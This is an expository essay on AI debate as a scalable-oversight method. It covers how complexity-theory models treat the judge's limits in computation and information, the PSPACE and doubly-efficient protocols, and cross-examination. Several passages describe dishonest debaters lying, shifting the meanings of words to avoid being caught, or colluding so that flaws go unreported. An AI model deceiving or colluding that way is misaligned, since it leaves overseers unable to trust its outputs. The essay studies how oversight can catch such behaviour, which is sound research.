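# Complexity-theoretic models of the judge in AI debate: limited computation and missing information

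## Two ways a judge can fall short, and the concepts needed to tell them apart

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check on their own. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge, whose verdict is used to train both. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and supported it with an analogy from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A formal procedure stands in for the human judge in this analogy. Later researchers have changed that procedure several times, with different assumptions about what the judge can do and what the judge knows. In the theorems, the judge is called the "verifier" and each debater a "prover".

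A judge can fail to settle a question because it has too little computation or because it lacks information. Suppose a judge holds the full printout of a calculation with a billion simple arithmetic steps, and an AI system asserts that the last line is right. The printout contains everything the judge needs, but checking it at one step a second would take more than thirty years. Now suppose someone tosses a coin in a locked room, leaves it there, and asks the judge how it landed. The judge could not work this out with any amount of thinking, because it has no information about how the coin landed.

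Let J(w) be everything the judge has or can look up when the world is in state w, and let A(w) be the correct answer in that state. The judge outside the locked room faces an *information gap*, because there are two possible states w and w′ with J(w) = J(w′) but A(w) ≠ A(w′). If there is no such pair, J(w) determines the answer, and the only remaining difficulty is working it out. The judge with the printout faces a *computation gap*, because this takes more steps than the judge can carry out.

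Everyday speech doesn't clearly separate missing information from limited computation. A 600-digit number determines its own prime factors, so a judge who does not know them lacks computation, even though the judge seems to lack a fact. Or suppose the person who tossed the coin writes down the result, encrypts the note with a system that an attacker with enough time could break by factoring a large public number, and gives it to the judge. If the judge knows the note is genuine, finding the result is now a computation problem, though in practice the judge still doesn't know how the coin landed.

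These are working definitions based on what the various formal models assume, and both depend on what the judge can look up. An information gap disappears if the judge can look up the missing fact. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) let the judge consult a black box that stands for human judgment and also for search results, camera readings and the outputs of other software. Whether a question involves a gap in computation or information depends on what the modeller includes in that box. A question about the whole internet is a matter of computation if the judge may open any page, but it may be a matter of information if the judge sees only the pages that debaters choose to show.

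The definition of the information gap is also strict. A judge who hears ten witnesses swear that a coin landed heads still has an information gap, because in some possible world all ten are lying. Nearly every empirical question would involve an information gap unless the modeller excludes such worlds, and the mathematics does not determine which worlds to exclude.

### Problems and their difficulty

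Complexity theory deals mostly in yes-or-no questions. A decision problem corresponds to a set, in the account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, and to solve the problem is to decide whether a given item belongs to the set. Is 91 in the set of primes? (No: it is 7 times 13.)

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in a 1936 paper. It has a finite set of possible states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* explains. It also has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules for the next move. Given enough tape and time, it can compute anything a laptop can.

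Theorists measure computation by how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the question. A machine runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For a question 100 symbols long, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. Theorists treat polynomial time as feasible and exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps, as infeasible. This convention is loose, because a machine that takes n⁵⁰ steps also runs in polynomial time.

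Four classes of problem matter for debate. P contains the decision problems a machine can solve in polynomial time, such as checking whether a shop receipt adds up.

NP contains the problems for which a "yes" has a proof that a machine can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof is to find. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow offers an everyday case in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post: find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone who receives a list of 300 names can confirm it by looking up 44,850 pairs. To find the list, nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups. (Strictly, the size of the group has to be part of the question, so that it can grow.)

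PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win at Go, on a board of any size but with a limit on the number of moves. A machine can play out one line of moves, record the winner, and reuse the same memory for the next line, so it needs little memory even though going through every line takes an enormous amount of time.

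NEXP resembles NP, except that the proof may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time. One example is the problem of deciding whether a few patterns of tile can cover a square floor so that all touching edges match, when the number of tiles along each side is thirty digits long. The question is short, but a layout proving that the answer is "yes" would have more tiles than anyone could list, although checking any two neighbours is trivial.

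Each of these classes contains the one before it: P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ NEXP. Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than NP, but not that NP is larger than P, or even that PSPACE is larger than P. On 3 December 2026, Konstantin Kakaes wrote in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that P versus NP was still open. Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about algebraic formulas that resembles P ≠ NP, but Fortnow concluded in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. So when a theorem pairs a polynomial-time judge with a debater who can solve anything in PSPACE, the debater can solve more problems than the judge only if P ≠ PSPACE, which researchers generally believe but have not proved.

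### Proofs, oracles and advice

In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks questions, often random ones, of a much stronger prover it does not trust, rather than only reading a written proof. Suppose the judge has two diagrams of friendships, each among 100 unnamed people, and an AI system claims that no relabelling of the people turns one diagram into the other. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to match up the people, too many to try. The judge can instead secretly pick one diagram at random, redraw it with the people shuffled, and ask the prover which diagram it came from. A strong enough prover is right every time if the claim is true, but can only guess if it is false, because the redrawn diagram could equally have come from either one. The chance that a false claim survives twenty rounds is about one in a million.

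Two properties make this a proof. *Completeness* means that true claims win with high probability when the prover argues them honestly. *Soundness* means that false claims win only with low probability, however the prover argues. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors adapt both properties to debate by fixing two numbers, c and s, with 1 ≥ c > ½ > s ≥ 0. If the right answer is "yes", the debater on that side must have an honest strategy that wins with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does. If the right answer is "no", the opponent must have an honest strategy that limits the "yes" side's probability of winning to at most s. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s. The soundness of a debate therefore depends on an honest opponent, whereas the verifier in an ordinary interactive proof must detect false claims without an opponent's help.

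An *oracle* is a black box that answers any yes-or-no query in one step, and no one can inspect how it works. Formally, it is a function from strings of some fixed length to a single bit. A machine consults it by writing a query on its tape and reading the reply.

An *advice string* is a fixed text of polynomial length that the judge has from the start and does not have to compute. It depends only on the length of the question, as if an examiner allowed one crib sheet for all questions of 100 characters and another for all questions of 101. The string can contain anything, including facts that no machine could compute, but it cannot be tailored to the particular question. Oracles and advice both enlarge what the judge "has or can look up", so both can move a question from one gap to the other.

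### The debate game and a substitution

In its simplest form, the game that Irving and his co-authors propose has five rules:

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss.

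The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

The first example in "AI safety via debate" shows both limited computation and missing information. Two debaters discuss where the judge should go on holiday, with Alice proposing Alaska and Bob proposing Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The paper explains why the judge might have stopped too early at each point. Before Alice's objection, the judge had not remembered the passport, and before Bob's reply, the judge did not know about the expedited service. More thought could fix the first problem because the judge already knows about the passport, but a judge who has never heard of the expedited service must look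 it up or take Bob's word for it.

Irving and colleagues used missing information as a substitute for limited computation in their experiments. They wanted debaters more capable than the judge, but in 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people. So they gave the debaters information that the judge could not see, and limited how much of it the debate could reveal. In their words, "we replace 'thinks better' with 'knows more'". For example, the judge in their trial with handwritten digits saw only a few pixels of each image.

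Substituting missing information for limited computation is convenient, since an experimenter can hide a text from anybody, but it means that the theorem and the experiment concern different kinds of judge. The PSPACE theorem in the same paper concerns a judge who has the whole question but too little time to solve it, and the debate ends at something small that this judge can work out alone. In the digit experiment, the judge has enough time but can't see the picture. That debate ends at something small that the judge has to be shown, and the rules guaranteed that the debaters could not lie about a pixel. Outside the laboratory, someone has to provide that guarantee, and Irving and colleagues accept that debate is useless over a coin that nobody ever reveals. The theorem therefore doesn't show that debate works for judges who lack facts, and success with a hidden picture doesn't show that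 a judge could follow reasoning beyond their own.

Recent work does not always distinguish limited computation from missing information. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) formally models each party's capability as a single number κ, and accuracy increases with κ. In this model, a judge who lacks time is equivalent to a judge who lacks facts if both have the same κ, although an extra hour would help only the first.

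The labels can be misapplied in experiments too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave their debaters no privileged text and describe the debaters' advantage as one of capability. But their questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't work it out by reasoning alone, so unless the participants could look it up, they faced an information gap. Debate still raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, presumably because one side's story fitted better with other things they knew.

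Some evidence suggests that the two gaps behave differently. Carro and colleagues, surveying earlier experiments, report that debate beats consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, when the debaters can read a text hidden from the judge. Without a hidden text, debate does not consistently beat a judge who answers the question alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in past work, with null effects especially where nothing is hidden from the judge. Its own experiments used code and logic tasks whose answers a program can check, which is close to a pure computation gap. Debate significantly outperformed consultancy in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. I don't put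 much weight on the contrast between hidden-text and open-text results, because the experiments also differ in their tasks, models and baselines.

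## The judge as a polynomial-time algorithm

For the PSPACE theorem in "AI safety via debate", Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H, which reads a statement and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. H can be any polynomial-time algorithm, and it never makes a mistake. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

The mathematics is older than AI debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of having unlimited provers argue before a polynomial-time verifier to a 1981 paper by Chandra and colleagues on "alternating" Turing machines. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) studies two players who argue over whether the answer to a question is "yes", and also finds that such debates can decide the problems in PSPACE.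 It compares the verifier to a voter too busy to hear more than a few sound bites. Irving and colleagues used the verifier to represent a person supervising AI systems.

### Adding turns to the debate

Without help, H can answer only questions in P, such as whether 300 named Facebook users are all friends with each other. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, in which people train an AI system on answers they can produce themselves.

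Now suppose an AI system, Alice, can give H some text x along with the question q. The answer is "yes" if some x makes H output 1, written ∃x. H(q, x). Questions that can be answered this way form the class NP. In the Facebook example, Alice supplies the 300 names. Irving and colleagues compare this setup to reinforcement learning, where the AI system must find a good solution and the person only needs to recognize one.

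Some questions also need an opponent. One example is whether Facebook could break up every group of 300 mutual friends by closing 100 accounts. If Alice lists 100 accounts, H still has to search the rest of the network for a surviving group, which it can't do in polynomial time as far as anyone knows. So Bob, a second AI system, searches for one. He replies with 300 remaining users who he says are mutual friends, and H checks his list. The answer is "yes" if Alice has some choice x such that, for every reply y, H rules in her favour: ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y).

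Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula.

| Statements before H decides | Formula | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Are these 300 users all friends? |
| 1 | ∃x. H(q, x) | NP | Are there 300 users who are all friends? |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Can closing 100 accounts break up every such group? |
| n, a fixed number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | |
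| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Can the first player force a win at Go with a turn limit? |

The last two rows have the same formula, but in the fourth row the number of turns is the same for questions of any length. In the fifth, it can grow with the length of the question, as the number of moves in a game of Go can grow with the size of the board.

### A debate about prime numbers

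Irving and colleagues use the counting of primes to show how a long debate can end in an easy check. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She has to say how many of them lie in each half of the range, and H checks that her two figures add up to 26. Bob then picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they carry on until only one number is left. One possible debate goes like this:

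| Round | Alice's figures | Bob challenges | True count there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 in 76–88, 2 in 89–100 | 76–88 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 in 76–82, 2 in 83–88 | 83–88 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 in 83–85, 1 in 86–88 | 86–88 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 in 86–87, 0 at 88 | 86–87 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 at 86, 1 at 87 | 87 | 0 |

Alice's figures in the first two rounds imply 15 primes up to 50 and 21 up to 75. Both counts are correct, so her extra prime must be above 75. After seven rounds she is committed to 87 being prime. H finds that it is 3 × 29, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but when two figures add up to a wrong total, at least one of them is wrong. If she had said 25 and split the range truthfully, Bob would have had nothing false to challenge.

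The debate takes seven rounds for numbers up to 100, 20 for numbers up to a million, and 100 for numbers up to 10³⁰. H does one addition per round and tests one number for primality at the end. H would have to test 10³⁰ numbers to count the primes up to 10³⁰ directly. Even the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 10¹⁵ steps.

Bob's job is much harder than H's. If he challenges 1–50 in the first round, where Alice's figure is correct, she can tell the truth from then on and win. To choose well, he has to know how many primes each half contains. In the model, he knows this by assumption. Li and colleagues point out that the 2018 protocol works for debaters with unlimited computation but can fail when both have equal, limited computation.

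### The proof for all of PSPACE

Irving and colleagues prove their theorem in two sentences by citing a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula like the one in the last row of the first table. The usual proof of that result uses the same halving trick as the prime debate.

Suppose a machine solves a yes-or-no problem with a polynomial amount of memory. A snapshot of the machine at any moment records its memory, its internal state and the position of its head. This takes m bits, where m is at most some fixed power of the question's length, so there are at most 2ᵐ different snapshots. If the machine ever returned to an earlier snapshot, it would repeat itself forever, so it must finish within 2ᵐ steps.

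Alice claims that the machine ends at "yes" and writes down its final snapshot. She also writes down the snapshot she says it reaches halfway, after 2ᵐ⁻¹ steps. If the machine finishes early, its snapshot stays the same. Bob picks the half of the computation that he thinks is wrong. Alice then gives the snapshot at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After m rounds they disagree about a single step, which H checks against the machine's table of rules.

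If the machine ends at "yes", Alice can give the true snapshot every time, and Bob never finds a false half. If it doesn't, at least one half of her claim is false whatever midpoint she gives, and Bob can keep choosing a false half until he reaches a single false step. A machine with 300-bit snapshots could run for about 10⁹⁰ steps, but a debate about it would take 300 rounds.

Debate can't decide problems outside PSPACE in this model, because a machine can search all the possible debates using only polynomial memory. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) states that polynomial-length debates with a polynomial-time verifier can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

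Irving and colleagues apply the same method to simulations, such as a physical process that runs for an exponential number of steps. The method works only if each step determines the next. When the steps involve chance, Alice can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible and none is wrong, but the final result is extremely unlikely. Fixing all the random events in advance as part of the question would help, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real AI systems could learn to play that version, especially if the process is chaotic.

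### What the judge must already have

H has the whole question, so it faces a computation gap but no information gap. It also has the rules for judging the last step. It can test whether 87 is prime, look up one move of a machine, or score a finished game of Go. It applies these rules without error, which is important because the verdict depends on a single check at the end. A judge who thinks 87 is prime gives Alice the win, even if the rest of the debate went perfectly. Irving and colleagues list the absence of mistakes among the model's simplifications, describing its judges as "limited but free of error".

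H doesn't need much memory, however. In the prime debate, it has to remember only the range in dispute and Alice's figure for it. Irving and colleagues consider a judge who can take in only three of a hundred statements at a time, and the PSPACE result still holds as long as each statement has polynomial length. They suspect that people judging under this restriction would make more mistakes.

The theorem also allows a different H for each problem. The H for counting primes contains a test for primes, and the H for Go contains the rules of Go, so neither could judge debates about the other problem. A single H could judge every problem if someone first translated each question into a standard kind of formula, but whoever wrote the translation would need the same knowledge of primes or Go. Either way, the model assumes that somebody already knows how to judge the problem.

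A human judge brings only the knowledge they already have. If the question is whether a company's accounts comply with tax law, a judge who has never read the tax code can't check even the smallest step. The theorem provides no way to find the right H, and it isn't enough that one exists. For example, a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in polynomial time, but nobody could have written it in 1900.

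Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, criticize earlier work for also assuming that the debaters know the judge. The theorem shows that a winning strategy exists, but an AI system in training still has to find it. In their model, the debaters start with a set of possible judges and can learn which one they face only from its verdicts. In some cases, debaters who oppose each other can't learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This is a difficulty for the 2018 proposal, which relies on opposition between the debaters to expose lies.

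### Checking an argument without understanding its terms

A judge may be able to check the last step of a debate without understanding what it is about. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof that is thousands of pages long, in an area of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729, and Bob says that the lemma follows easily from earlier results. They narrow the disagreement down to four statements from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics:

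1. Any free functor from sets to groups is a left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. A functor never has more than one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor from sets to groups.

Both debaters accept the first three statements, but Alice says that the fourth is false. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the fourth follows from the first three, and rule against her. Alice can't switch to disputing the third statement, because she has already said that the first mistake is in the fourth.

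The judge never learns whether the first three statements are true. It relies on them only because both debaters accept them, and it has to trust that one debater would have objected to a false one. The debate thus lets a judge who knows nothing about category theory settle a question about it by judging only the logic.

Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw. Their own example shows how easily that could happen, because it leaves out a qualification. Left adjoints are unique only "up to isomorphism", meaning that there can be several, which differ in ways the theory ignores. A judge who doesn't know the subject can't tell whether the omission matters, so the other debater has to notice it and explain why it does.

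Irving and colleagues also have a more general doubt about informal concepts. A judge can check whether someone has followed a mechanical procedure, even with unfamiliar terms, but much human reasoning uses complex concepts that nobody knows how to formalize. If an expert says that a treaty is "stable" or that an experiment is "well designed", the judge can't check the conclusion by matching words. Some arguments may also depend on methods of reasoning that people don't yet understand. Irving and colleagues compare this to explaining how to combine several pieces of evidence to someone who doesn't understand probability. The debater would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound, which they accept might be impossible.

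### Whether "polynomial time" describes a person

One objection to the model is that complexity classes describe how work grows as questions get longer, while people have fixed limits. Multiplying a trillion numbers together is in P, but nobody could do it by hand. SAT, a type of logic puzzle, is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP, yet most people could solve a SAT puzzle with fewer than ten conditions. Puzzles limited to that size are technically in P, but we can't infer from a problem's being in P that a person could solve it.

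The difference can be very large in practice. Suppose two AI systems debate the output of a program that uses one megabyte of memory. By the method in the proof, each of Alice's snapshots is at least a megabyte long, and the debate could last eight million rounds, which would produce at least eight terabytes of text. This counts as feasible under the theorem, but no person could read that much.

A defender of the model can reply that the proof is an analogy for how debate could turn a weak ability into a stronger one. Researchers similarly value proofs that a learning algorithm would find the best strategy given unlimited data, because an algorithm that fails even under ideal conditions is a poor place to start. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They think the result suggests that,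 above some level of judging ability, the AI systems rather than the judge limit what debate can achieve, but they leave open whether people are above that level.

The prime debate supports this reply without relying on polynomial time. For numbers up to 10³⁰, the judge does about a hundred additions, which takes an hour or so with a pocket calculator, and then uses a computer to test one number. But the theorem covers the megabyte example too, so the length of the debate and the size of its statements matter a great deal. For debates that would run too long, Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater argue that the question can't be settled within the limit, say 100 moves, and prove it by holding out that long against an opponent who is trying to win quickly.

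Lechner and colleagues raise a different problem, about the debaters. They argue that AI systems are unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE problems, because a Turing machine, or a quantum version of one, can probably simulate any physical computer efficiently. They think that when an AI system seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does when it predicts the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. They conclude that AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from knowing facts that people haven't learned. The first part of this argument is convincing, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A judge can lack the computation to answer questions that are well inside P, such as whether the printout with a billion lines of arithmetic is correct. An AI system that checks the printout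 in a second has a huge computational advantage without solving anything NP-hard.

The limits on real AI systems still weaken the case for safety. The theorem shows that honesty wins under perfect play. If no physical machine can play perfectly on the hardest PSPACE problems, the theorem doesn't establish how trained debaters will behave on them. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play almost perfectly will also be honest, though they admit this is "far from a solid argument". Brown-Cohen and colleagues later dealt with part of the problem by proving results in which the honest debater wins with limited computation, before a judge that can consult human judgment as an oracle.

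## Human judgment as an oracle

The judge in the 2018 theorem is an algorithm H, but nobody knows how to write an algorithm for human judgment. For example, whether a contract clause is fair depends on what people would say about it, and the only sure way to find out is to ask. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore replace H with an oracle that represents human judgment. The two debaters and the verifier can all query it.

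The change also lets Brown-Cohen and colleagues count human answers separately from other work. The 2018 model only requires H to run in polynomial time, so a debate could satisfy it and still call for thousands of human decisions, which are slow and expensive. They give the example of training an AI system to draft legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Every passage has to be right, but if lawyers read the whole contract, that work produces only one training example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues aim to determine whether the contract is correct with a fixed number of human answers, however long it is.

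*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same model, adds a historical example. Robert Moses, an unelected New York official, drafted state laws containing a few phrases that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them did not notice. In a debate, an equally skilled opponent would have pointed out those phrases, and the legislators would have needed to read nothing else.

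The new model separates two jobs that H did. V, the verifier, is now a mechanical procedure that applies the rules of the debate and checks routine steps. When a step calls for judgment, V sends a question to a person.

### The definition

Let M be a procedure that would answer the question if someone carried it out in full. M can be a program or a set of instructions in ordinary language, and some of its steps are queries to the oracle. If M takes T steps, a full run could need as many as T human answers. According to Irving, these models assume that running M in full would give a safe answer but would be impractical.

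Alice argues that M's answer is "yes" and Bob argues that it is "no". A debate protocol's resource use is written (P, V, q), where the honest debater takes at most P steps, and the verifier takes at most V steps and makes q oracle queries. The protocol decides a problem if the honest side wins with the probabilities c and s defined earlier. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query, as in the protocols below, the honest side can win every time.

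The limit P applies only to the honest debater, who must win even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a formal version of the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying. The 2018 model allowed rules under which an honest debater could win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real AI system could do.

A debate is *doubly efficient* if P is polynomial in the length of the question and the verifier does far less work. V's running time should grow no faster than the length of the question and the length of a single query, and q should ideally be a constant. The term comes from earlier work on delegating computation to one untrusted machine. Li and colleagues adopt this framework, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes double efficiency as the property that extends oversight to computations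 the verifier could not perform itself.

### The midpoint protocol

The simplest doubly-efficient protocol reuses the halving trick from the PSPACE proof. Alice gives snapshots of M, and Bob keeps choosing the half he disputes until a single step is left. V checks that the snapshots are well formed and then checks the remaining step. If that step is an oracle query, V asks a person and compares the person's answer with Alice's.

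(As printed in the paper, the protocol continues in the half that Bob has not disputed. This must be a slip, because the proof works only with the disputed half.)

For a run of a million steps, the debate takes about twenty rounds and needs at most one human answer. Alice runs M once and keeps a record. Bob reruns the disputed stretch in each round, but its length halves every time, so he simulates about two million steps in total.

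The protocol also works if M runs for exponentially many steps using polynomial memory, which recovers the 2018 result for PSPACE. But the honest debaters then need exponential time, so the debate is guaranteed to be doubly efficient only when M runs in polynomial time.

V still has to read every snapshot in full, so the protocol saves V little work when M needs nearly as much memory as time. In a long contract, for example, a late clause may depend on any earlier one, so a snapshot may have to hold most of the document.

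### Cross-examination

To avoid this cost, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow *cross-examination*. It gives the participants two extra powers: they can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate, and V can read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it. The protocol becomes very short:

1. Alice writes out the whole run of M, including her prediction of the oracle's answer to each query.
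2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries that it depends on.
3. V reads only those entries and checks the step, using at most one oracle query. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If Alice's transcript is honest, she wins whichever step Bob names. If it is false, Bob should run M himself and name the first entry that differs from his own run. Every entry before it is right, so it must break a rule. Suppose the first difference is on line 40, which wrongly gives 7 + 5 as 13, and line 41 adds 2 to get 15. Bob wins by naming line 40. He would lose by naming line 41, because its total is false but follows correctly from line 40.

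V also needs a list of the earlier entries that matter. Bob supplies it, and the proof assumes it is correct. A dishonest Bob could make a sound step look unsound by leaving out an entry. This is easy to prevent if M always reads its records in an order fixed in advance. It is harder to prevent with a contract, where a clause's meaning may depend on a definition forty pages earlier that the human rater has never seen.

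The table lists the resources used by both protocols and by a third that starts from a proposed solution. S is the amount of memory M uses, and l is the length of an oracle query. O(T log T) means at most a fixed multiple of T log T, where log T is about 20 when T is a million steps.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Oracle queries by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (Theorem 5.1) | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | At most 1 |
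| Cross-examination (Theorem 5.3) | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | At most 1 |
| Proposed solution (Theorem 7.1) | O(T log T), once Alice has the solution | O(l log T) | At most 1 |

The third protocol covers questions of the form "is there a solution that people would accept after checking it thoroughly?" Alice first writes down a solution, such as a draft contract, and M is now the procedure for checking it. The debate then proceeds by cross-examination. If no acceptable solution exists, any draft Alice offers must fail M somewhere, and Bob can find the failure by running M. The theorem does not count the time Alice spends finding the solution, which may be the hardest part. (It also states her time as O(T), but the proof relies on the cross-examination protocol, which takes O(T log T).)

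### Where cross-examination came from

None of these protocols involves questioning a copy of a debater. They need only V's power to read selectively, although copies are useful when human answers vary at random. Questioning copies was the original purpose of cross-examination. *Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on work at OpenAI, describes how they developed cross-examination after running debates between people about tricky physics problems, in which dishonest debaters kept using ambiguous words to avoid being caught.

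In one of their examples, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, counting two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two are 5 and 7, but the debater has already counted 5 among the smaller primes. If it excludes 5, there is only one. The debater would like to choose a meaning after hearing the objection, so the opponent asks an earlier copy of the debater, which has not heard it, what "between" means. The opponent can then attack the error that follows from the copy's answer.

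Cross-examination also lets debaters with unlimited computation settle every problem in NEXP. In the tiling problem from earlier, nobody could read the layout that Alice claims exists, but V can ask one copy of Alice which tile goes on a square and ask another copy about the square next to it. Neither copy knows what V asked the other. If a valid layout exists, the copies can all answer from the same one, such as the first in alphabetical order. If none exists, their answers must clash somewhere, and Bob tells V where to ask. Copies that answer at random will contradict each other when V asks several of them the same question.

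Alice and Bob would need astronomical computing power to play this game, so the NEXP result is about what V can check and gives no assurance about real debaters. Barnes and colleagues also suspect that their version of the game has no equilibrium, because each debater gains by being predictable to its own copies and unpredictable to the opponent's. That could make training unstable. The protocol in which Alice writes out the whole transcript avoids this problem because she commits to every answer before Bob replies.

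### A review of caffeine studies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their model with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher gives an AI system a plan, M, for reviewing the published studies, which are the input to M.

| Step in the plan | Computation or oracle query? |
|---|---|
| Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students | Computation if the literature is part of the input; a query if M has to consult a search engine |
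| Exclude studies with clear methodological flaws | A query to human judgment for each study |
| Keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks | Mostly computation, if the studies report these details clearly |
| Combine the results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies | Computation |
| Use meta-regression to measure what explains the differences between studies | Computation |

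Suppose the search finds 400 studies. Carrying out the plan with human raters would take 400 judgments about flaws. In the debate, Alice predicts all 400 and writes out the rest of the analysis. If she throws out a sound study because its result is inconvenient, Bob names that decision and V asks a person about that one study. If she miscalculates the average effect instead, V can redo the disputed sum without asking anyone. (In the full version of the example, people may disagree about a flaw, so Alice predicts how many would see one.)

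The researcher could also ask only the question about caffeine and let Alice write the plan. Her plan, with a justification for each step, is then the proposed solution. M becomes an instruction to check that every step is clearly justified and then carry out the plan. This adds many queries to human judgment, but V still makes at most one.

The theorem guarantees that the verdict matches what the plan would have concluded, but that conclusion may be wrong about caffeine. If journals rejected every trial that found no benefit, the published literature could look the same whether or not caffeine works. The debate closes the researcher's computation gap about what the plan would conclude, but not the information gap about caffeine itself.

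### Who may query the oracle

In the formal model, the debaters and the verifier V all query the same oracle, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret these queries differently in practice. When a debater queries the oracle, it predicts what people would say, based on its training, and it need not report that prediction honestly. When V queries the oracle, a person answers. Only V's queries count towards the human labour required, so that amount stays the same however many judgments the debaters predict.

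People answer queries only during training. When the trained system is in use, Alice and Bob still debate, but no person takes part. Users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw, so their protection depends on whether training has made Bob able and willing to object.

The limit on V's queries makes the two gaps hard to tell apart. V could look up the human answer about any of the 400 studies, so in principle it has all the information it needs. But after one query, V cannot tell whether Alice predicted the other 399 judgments correctly. V accepts them because Bob, who has checked them all, chose to dispute a different one. If Bob is incompetent or is colluding with Alice, V has no evidence about the other 399.

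The oracle can also hold facts, such as search results and camera readings. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses it to represent an external database such as the web. If the oracle includes a camera in the locked room, V can learn with one query how the coin landed.

However, the reason for not counting the debaters' queries applies less well to facts. A language model may be able to predict from its training data what people would say about a badly designed study, but not what a camera will record tomorrow. For that query, both debaters and V need real access to the same camera. If only Alice can see the recording, the model no longer describes the debate. If answering a query requires a six-week trial, the theorem's assumption that a debater gets any answer in one step leaves out most of the time and work involved.

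### Two demands on the debaters

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that their theorems cover only computations that a person could have checked by reading the whole transcript. Alice must be able to write the transcript, it must have polynomial length, and V or a human rater must be able to check each step. An AI system that recognizes a promising drug from patterns in its training data may have no such transcript, even if it is right.

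*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* contains a partial answer based on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical computation with only a polynomial slowdown. An AI system's reasoning is a computation, so it can be broken into small, checkable steps with at most a polynomial increase in length. According to the post, though, the result may still be far too long to write.

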